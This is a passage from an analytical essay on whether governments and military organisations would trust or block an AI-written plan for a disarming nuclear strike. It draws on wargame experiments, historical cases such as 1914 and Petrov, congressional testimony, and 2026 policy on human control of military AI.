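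Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. They chose a head of state, a defence minister and other officials, and worked through two crises in about three hours. In the milder crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the more serious one, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

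Schneider and colleagues assigned teams at random to four conditions. Some teams learned that they had a new cyber exploit for attacking the neighbour's NC3, some that the neighbour had a similar exploit against them, some learned both, and some neither. The briefing gave the teams' exploit "a high probability of success". It would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long, or how long the exploit would remain usable.

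| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used its exploit in the serious crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the serious crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None to use | 0% |

Most teams with the exploit used it once the crisis became serious, although the briefing gave them no real evidence that it would work. Of the teams with only the exploit, 45 per cent had already used it in the milder crisis. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the serious crisis, although nobody had told them that such a weapon existed or was reliable.

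The most common reason players gave was that they wanted to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many thought a cyberattack was less likely than bombing to cause escalation, partly because it might stay secret. Some teams that were vulnerable themselves wanted to use their exploit before the neighbour used its own.

The exploit also encouraged attacks of other kinds. In the serious crisis, 43 teams wrote plans that explicitly described attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids, and only four planned to attack without it. One team planned something very close to a disarming first strike, though with conventional weapons. It intended to disable the command network and then "use conventional attacks to destroy Other Country's nuclear weapons".

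No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly six teams with only the exploit and three with both used them. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine had it would have been less than 1 per cent. The difference between the six and the three could easily be luck.

These nine teams did not necessarily attempt a full disarming strike, because nuclear use could take many forms. Even with the exploit, most teams did not fire a nuclear weapon. One player wanted to use the cyberattack to remove the neighbour's second strike and then "overwhelm them with our nuke", but the rest of the team overruled the idea. Another reported being "impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. Advisers cannot outvote a real American president.

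Players responded very differently to their exploit and their vulnerability, although the briefings described both in nearly the same uncertain terms. Teams tended to believe their exploit would work. Teams with only the vulnerability became more cautious, and about 60 per cent of their players in the milder crisis said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would launch. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an attack is more dangerous than fear of being attacked.

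This does not necessarily contradict Schelling's argument that fear can drive two sides to war, because a team that had only a vulnerability had no good way to disarm its neighbour. Under the earlier formula, such a team should also wait, since even great fear does not justify a strike that will almost certainly fail. In the serious crisis, teams with both a vulnerability and the exploit used the exploit slightly more often than teams with the exploit alone, but in the milder crisis they used it only about half as often. They did not use nuclear weapons more often in either crisis.

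Fear also led some vulnerable teams to give lower-ranking commanders permission to launch, or to plan automatic retaliation. One team ordered commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on its command network, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. An opponent that used an exploit against the network could therefore have caused the nuclear war it was trying to prevent. A leader relying on an AI planner would need it to predict such an order, which the enemy might give only after the crisis began.

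The vulnerable teams hoped that automation would deter their neighbour, and there is some support for that. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how British members of parliament and two samples of the British public reacted to Russian nuclear threats. They found some, though inconsistent, evidence that threats were more believable when a machine would carry them out. The public thought automation made an accidental nuclear launch more likely, but the politicians did not show the same concern, so experience in politics may not make people more suspicious of machines.

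Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave players a more powerful exploit than most states could expect to have. It would be realistic only against a highly centralised network with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later paper, makes the related argument that a network's structure determines how well cyberattacks on it can work. The game shows how people might behave if they believed in such a weapon, but not that they would be right to believe in it.

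The wargame is also limited as evidence about trust, because players usually assume that the organisers' briefing is true. The game would make little sense otherwise. A president, by contrast, would know that the planners might be wrong or might want a particular answer. But the teams that invented an exploit themselves had no briefing to justify their belief in it, and their behaviour is some of the clearest evidence that people can be too ready to believe in a secret technological advantage.

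### Uncertain claims about AI

RAND has run exercises in which experts play a US National Security Council dealing with advanced AI. In the scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. Across four sessions, they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own.

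*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. The scenario involved viruses designed with AI, and players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had made biological weapons somewhat more dangerous or had changed the threat completely.

Neither exercise involved a disarming strike or measured whether players trusted an AI system's advice. But they do suggest that a government's response could depend on what its members thought of AI before the meeting began. Two presidents given the same assurance and evidence might disagree about whether the AI had made a breakthrough or was making things up.

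### What games leave out

Wargame players don't face the real consequences of ordering a nuclear strike, which could make them bolder than they would be in a crisis. They could also be more patient, because they are not exhausted and afraid for their families. Nobody knows which effect is larger. To explain why researchers use games, *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a study of another experimental wargame, quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan, who observed that "we have no empirical data beyond 1945" about what happens when nuclear weapons are used.

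The teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* also never found out whether their exploit worked, since nobody played the neighbour or ruled on the result. In a real crisis, leaders would watch the enemy react and could change their minds. They might have weeks to question the planners before deciding, whereas the players had about an hour and a half for each crisis.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI influences people making nuclear decisions. In a useful game, the organisers would give every team the same plan for a disarming strike and vary whether generals or an AI system assured them it would work. They could also vary the stated odds of success and whether anyone had tested more than the plan's individual parts. They could hide a serious mistake in the plan and record how many teams looked for it. No published game appears to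 have used this design.

Such an experiment would need about 200 teams for each version of the briefing to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of teams that attacked. With five people to a team, comparing just two versions would take around 2,000 players, more than three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited.

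## Whether military organisations would block or push the plan

In the wargame with the secret cyber exploit, a handful of players could agree on an attack in about an hour and a half. A real plan for a disarming strike would have to pass through planners, intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders before it reached a president, and the crews who launch the weapons would then have to carry it out. Officers who dislike unproven systems, and who might have to answer for a disaster, could stop the plan, even if it would have worked. But military organisations have also pushed their governments to adopt untested plans, and they often conceal their own mistakes.

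### Reasons to expect caution

Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, writes, "Militaries want their systems to work." He reports that the difficulty of fully validating AI is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. He also thinks so much could go wrong in a strike on mobile launchers that an attacker would probably hesitate.

Soldiers have often distrusted new technology even when it worked. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to faster-loading breech-loaders, and this preference probably hurt their army. A survey about a decade ago suggested that soldiers who call in air support preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones, even if both had identical capabilities.

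Horowitz describes trust in a technology as passing through three stages. At first, people expect more than the technology can deliver and stop looking for its mistakes. His example is the American Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 because they trusted their system's identification. Accidents and disappointments then create a "trust gap", in which the technology has become better than people believe. With more experience, expectations come to match performance, which he calls calibration. He presents this as a rough model, since an accident can set adoption back and some technologies never go through a period of hype.

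Under this model, a military could accept a bad plan in the first stage and reject a good one in the second. It could never reach the third stage for disarming strikes, because nobody can gain experience with them. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious reliability problems.

Jon Wolfsthal, who handled arms control in Barack Obama's White House, told WIRED in 2025 that he had been in the room when several presidents discussed nuclear weapons, and that they did not trust anybody with such decisions. He had also heard people propose a computer that would use everything Putin or Xi had ever said or written to predict what they would do, and he asked how anyone would know whether Putin believed his own words.

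This testimony is useful because the adviser watched presidents at work, but it is one person's account and does not concern an offer to disarm an enemy. A president who trusts nobody might also distrust generals who say the plan will fail.

### Planners, analysts and lawyers

The first people who could refuse to help are the AI's developers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report summarising a meeting of more than 60 experts, includes a suggestion that AI companies rule out any role for their systems in authorising a launch. That would still allow a system to write the plan. The report also mentions a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 over the military use of AI. A refusal would probably only delay the plan, because the government could turn to another company or adapt a model whose weights are public.

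Military planners could delay the plan by asking for more simulations, more satellite passes or more warheads for each target. They could also weaken it, for example by presenting it to the president as a way to limit damage rather than disarm the enemy. But an AI system could produce plans much faster than planners could check them. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting said that methods for testing advanced AI were still immature and that models could be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They wanted evaluators to test people and AI systems working together.

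Intelligence agencies could refuse to vouch for the target list, but their doubts might not reach the public or even the president. In October 2002 the State Department's analysts disagreed with the main American estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They were right, but the government's public version of the estimate left out many of the caveats.

Having many reviewers helps less if they all use the same AI system. Suppose six offices review the plan and each has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one will spot it is 88 per cent. If all six rely on the same AI-written summary, that chance could be close to 30 per cent.

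Lawyers take part in every stage of nuclear planning, according to *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), the written testimony of a former head of US Strategic Command. They apply three principles from the law of war. An attack must serve a military purpose and distinguish military targets from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

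A military lawyer's judgment of whether a strike is proportionate depends partly on the planner's forecast. If an AI system overestimates the chance that a strike will remove the threat of retaliation, it also overestimates the military advantage, and more civilian deaths may seem acceptable. A lawyer who cannot check the forecast would have trouble objecting. Lawyers also approve many plans long before anyone uses them, so a president in a crisis might choose a plan whose legal approval was based on an old estimate.

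Congress might also have a say. At the hearing where Kehler testified, Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that a president would need congressional authorisation to start a war with a nuclear state. But presidents of both parties have often used force without it, and a public debate would destroy the surprise the strike depends on. The Congressional Research Service lists several recent bills on first use, including one that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war had not been declared.

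### The president and the commander

At a Senate hearing on nuclear launch authority on 14 November 2017, General Kehler said that the military must refuse an illegal order, even from the president. A senator asked what he would have done with an order that had skipped the usual consultations. Kehler replied that he would have raised questions and would have said, "I am not ready to proceed." When the senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019).

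McKeon suggested that the president could tell the defence secretary to order the commander to act, and could replace either of them if they resisted. He said this would cause a constitutional crisis. In a disarming strike, though, the president would choose the date and could find a more willing commander beforehand.

The duty to refuse is also limited to illegal orders. A commander who thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of success may consider it madness, but an unwise order can still be lawful. The commander could argue that the order was illegal because an attack so likely to fail served no military purpose, or because the expected deaths were excessive. Lawyers for the president would probably respond by citing the AI system's estimate of a 97 per cent chance of success.

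Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified at the same hearing, distinguished between the military waking the president to report an attack and an angry president waking the military to demand one. In the second case, he expected many people to ask questions and slow things down. An AI-planned strike might not resemble either case. Commanders might have brought the plan to the president and spent weeks recommending it, in which case they would have no reason to obstruct the order.

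Officials have sometimes tried to add informal checks. In 1974, as President Nixon's position collapsed, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was not in the chain of command for a nuclear launch, but would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". A chairman who trusted the AI system as much as the president did would have little to add.

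In January 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether anything limited his global powers, and he replied that only his own morality and mind could stop him. The article *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* raises the concern that these were the only constraints on his using nuclear weapons against Iran. That slightly overstates his freedom to act, because a president needs other people to carry out an attack, although the law does not require any of them to agree that it is wise.

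### What crews could stop

Launch crews would receive a coded order without the reasoning behind it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to command nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Kehler argued in his statement that crews must be fully confident that their superiors have dealt with the legal questions. He warned that conflicting signals could cause confusion or paralysis at a critical moment.

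The launch system is also designed to work even if some officers do not cooperate. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, explained that five crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles and that any two crews can launch them. If each crew independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the launch would fail about once in 2,200 times. If that chance were 50 per cent, the launch would still fail only about 19 per cent of the time.

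A submarine captain who refused the order could keep all the submarine's missiles from firing, but this might not prevent a nuclear war. If the other forces attacked on schedule, some of the submarine's targets would survive and could retaliate. A few refusals after the order went out could therefore cause the failure that the doubters feared, which gives them a strong reason to speak up earlier.

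### Keeping the plan secret

People who would doubt the plan may never hear about it, because a disarming strike depends on surprise and leaders would want to tell as few people as possible. Before the failed 1961 landing by CIA-backed exiles at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, the planners did not officially tell the head of the CIA's analysis branch what they were doing. The people most likely to know whether Cubans would rise up against Fidel Castro therefore had little chance to comment.

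Suppose that 2,000 people in a government know enough to review a plan for a disarming strike and that five of them would recognise a fatal mistake in it. If leaders show the plan to 100 of the 2,000, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of those five is about 23 per cent. With 500 reviewers, it rises to about 76 per cent. But leaders would probably not choose at random, and they might leave out people known for raising objections.

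AI could make this problem worse by doing work that once required large staffs. A plan that would once have taken thousands of officers to prepare might take only a few dozen, all of whom could be enthusiasts. Feaver's argument that many people would ask questions depends on many people being involved. Leaders who wanted criticism could use the same technology to help a small, separate team criticise the plan.

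### Who would answer for a machine's mistake

In earlier experiments, people who expected to answer for their decisions were sometimes more careful with automated advice. American policy is meant to preserve that responsibility. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

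If the strike fails, it may be unclear who is to blame. The president would have relied on the general, the general on the AI system, and its developers on the intelligence they received. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) explains that people often cannot tell how a neural network reached a decision, and may lack the time or information to challenge it. An investigation could reconstruct a staff officer's mistake much more easily than a neural network's, but after a failed disarming strike there might not be a government left to investigate.

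Fear of blame could make officers more cautious. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people absorb the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong. A general who expected this might insist on more evidence. But a general who blocked the strike could also be blamed if the enemy then attacked, especially if the AI system had predicted the attack. Going along with a respected system could be safer for the general's career.

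The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar decision in September 1983, when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He reported a malfunction instead of an attack because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. Petrov was right, but Messmer notes that he received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

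His case is good evidence that one careful person can overrule a machine, but he had a simple reason for doubt. An officer reviewing a plan with thousands of steps might have only a feeling that something was wrong, while the machine could answer every specific question about it.

### Generals who wanted to attack

The experience of 1914 suggests that officers would not necessarily hold back a reckless government. Germany's war plan required its army to march through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready to fight. Nobody had tried anything like it, and Alfred von Schlieffen, who outlined the plan in 1905, acknowledged that Germany did not have enough troops for it. France also attacked, and about 27,000 of its soldiers were killed on 22 August alone.

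The political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera published influential explanations of these plans in 1984. Snyder argued that attacking appealed to officers because it allowed them to follow their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's. The promise of quick victories also helped justify keeping armies large and free from political interference. Van Evera stressed the danger of everyone believing that the attacker would win. Governments that held this belief hurried to mobilise, kept their plans secret and looked for a chance to fight before their rivals grew stronger. German generals, for example, expected Russia to complete a large military expansion by about 1917.

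Generals could also influence their governments by telling them what was possible. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and asked to send the whole army against Russia. The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise such a change. The officer in charge of the railways later insisted that he could have managed it. The German chancellor had reportedly learned only on 31 July that the plan called for seizing the Belgian city of Liège almost immediately.

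A president might have just as much trouble questioning an AI-written plan, because it would be hard to dispute a claim that the timing depends on 8,000 connected steps. But a good AI system could rewrite the plan overnight, which Moltke's staff could not do, so officers would find it harder to claim that the president had no alternative.

Historians still argue about how fixed the German plan was and how many generals really expected a short war. Moltke privately feared a long one but still urged his government to fight. Civilian leaders also wanted or accepted the war, so the plans alone do not explain it. AI Frontiers describes today's widespread belief that AI rewards whoever strikes first as a similar mistake.

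Early in the nuclear age, some American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union while it was still weak. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering a deliberate war before the Soviet Union built a large force of hydrogen bombs. The head of the Army strongly objected, and President Eisenhower rejected preventive war as official policy later that year.

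The political scientist Scott Sagan has used such cases to argue that officers are more likely than civilians to favour preventive war, because they tend to see war as inevitable in the long run and their training leads them to concentrate on winning it. In Cuba, too, the chiefs were keener to attack than Kennedy was. General Caine's warnings to Trump about Iran are a partial counterexample. On this record, a cautious president has often been the best protection, so if a president already wanted to strike, nobody could count on the generals to object.

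### How organisations hide their failures

A leader also needs honest reports about the planning system. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to compare two theories. According to the first, well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology safely through training, backups and learning from mistakes. According to the second, normal accident theory, serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where faults spread faster than people can correct them.

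Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the record, which he had expected to support the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers and contractors at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana bypassed safeguards to get the first Minuteman missiles ready quickly. On 28 October 1962 a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two.

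Organisations often fail to learn from incidents like these. Units that report their own mistakes risk punishment, and commanders have reasons to describe a near-disaster as proof that the safeguards worked. Feaver told the Senate hearing that when headquarters imposes rules that make a job too difficult, people on the ground invent ways around them, and their superiors may not know. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating, so their high scores were a poor measure of what they knew.

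An AI planner's record could become misleading in the same way. If the system produced an absurd plan in an exercise, its sponsors might blame the operator, rerun the exercise and record a success. A president could then receive a list of successful exercises that left out the failures, even if nobody had lied about any result on the list.

Defenders of the nuclear forces can reply that in eight decades no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident and nobody has launched one without permission. That record is impressive, though Horowitz notes that people still disagree about how much of it came from luck. But it is a record of preventing accidents and unauthorised launches, so it does not show that the same organisations would correctly judge whether a deliberate attack would work.

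Congress created an independent office for operational testing at the Pentagon in 1983, partly because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and remove duplicated work. The services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders can now challenge the results, while AI is making weapons harder to assess.

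### Rulers without a check

A ruler who personally controls the armed forces may face even less resistance. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that dictators who answered to no one else in their regime started more conflicts than other governments and did worse in their wars. Autocrats whose colleagues could remove them behaved more like democratic leaders. Officials who depend on a ruler's favour may not tell him that his plan will fail, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 suggested.

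Horowitz expects autocrats to find AI attractive because they distrust their own soldiers. An officer who secretly opposes the regime might disobey a nuclear order, and automation could leave fewer people able to do so. AI Frontiers, however, argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up important decisions, citing China, where only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. Both could be right, since a ruler could keep the decision for himself and use AI in place of the people who would carry it out.

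An AI system might give such a ruler more honest advice than his ministers do, because it has no career to protect. But if it predicted that his favourite plan would fail, its developers might adjust it out of fear for their own careers, and perhaps their families.

### Rules and practice in late 2026

Official promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern who makes the final decision. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, section 1638 of the defence law for 2025 also calls for human involvement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Shanahan notes that the agreement was not binding.

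Two years later, on 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement would go further, covering far more than nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

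The Pentagon's general rule on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every attack. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Wolfsthal as saying that the Pentagon had "no standing guidance" on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control. A senior official told Hirsh only that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons.

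Lawmakers have tried to add detail, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported one such attempt in July. Noah Tan writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that people do not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The armed forces are under pressure to adopt AI quickly. The Pentagon published an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo set deadlines for it two months later. None of these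 steps gives AI a role in launching nuclear weapons, but an officer who asked for another year of testing would now be resisting a presidential priority.

There is also little sign that China wants to automate nuclear decisions. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for that purpose, according to AI Frontiers. But public requests are unlikely to include a country's most secret projects, and a strike planner might appear in them as ordinary software for analysing satellite images.

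Recent wars show how little time people may spend on each machine recommendation. If American forces struck 10,000 targets in Iran in four weeks, they struck one about every four minutes on average. Each target could have received more than four minutes of attention, because many officers worked at once. In Gaza, Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, though the Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting could move faster than people could verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

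A president considering a disarming strike would have much more time than that. The bigger danger is that hundreds of officers would have learned in these wars to approve the system's suggestions, and would bring that habit to nuclear planning.

### What human control leaves open

A president could follow all these rules and still rely almost entirely on a machine. Suppose an AI system considers 10,000 plans and shows the planners the best 20. They choose three for the president, who reads a page about each and picks one. A human has made the final decision, but the system has rejected 9,980 alternatives that no person saw. Some of them might have combined a blockade with negotiations. The Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure could receive algorithm-written lists of options that leave out more creative solutions.

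The 2022 review's promise to keep people involved in "informing" the president may not solve this problem, because an officer who reads an AI system's conclusions aloud is also informing the president. To make the promise meaningful, a government would have to say how much of the analysis people must do themselves, or at least be able to check.

The president might not know that AI had influenced the advice. Shanahan expects AI to spread through ordinary intelligence and weapons systems whose results eventually reach nuclear planners. One program might label a truck as a missile launcher, another might summarise the day's sightings, and an analyst might use both in a report that never mentions AI. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Federation of American Scientists recommends new testing and approval whenever a tool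 introduced for a modest job, such as sorting images, moves closer to a decision.

Disclosure would help only if the president could act on it. Before a crisis, a government could pay a second team to estimate the strike's chances of success without using the planner's output, and give the team's leader the right to brief the president in private. If the two estimates differed widely, the president would at least know that the experts disagreed. But a president who wanted to strike could still choose the higher estimate, and no rule about human control would forbid it.
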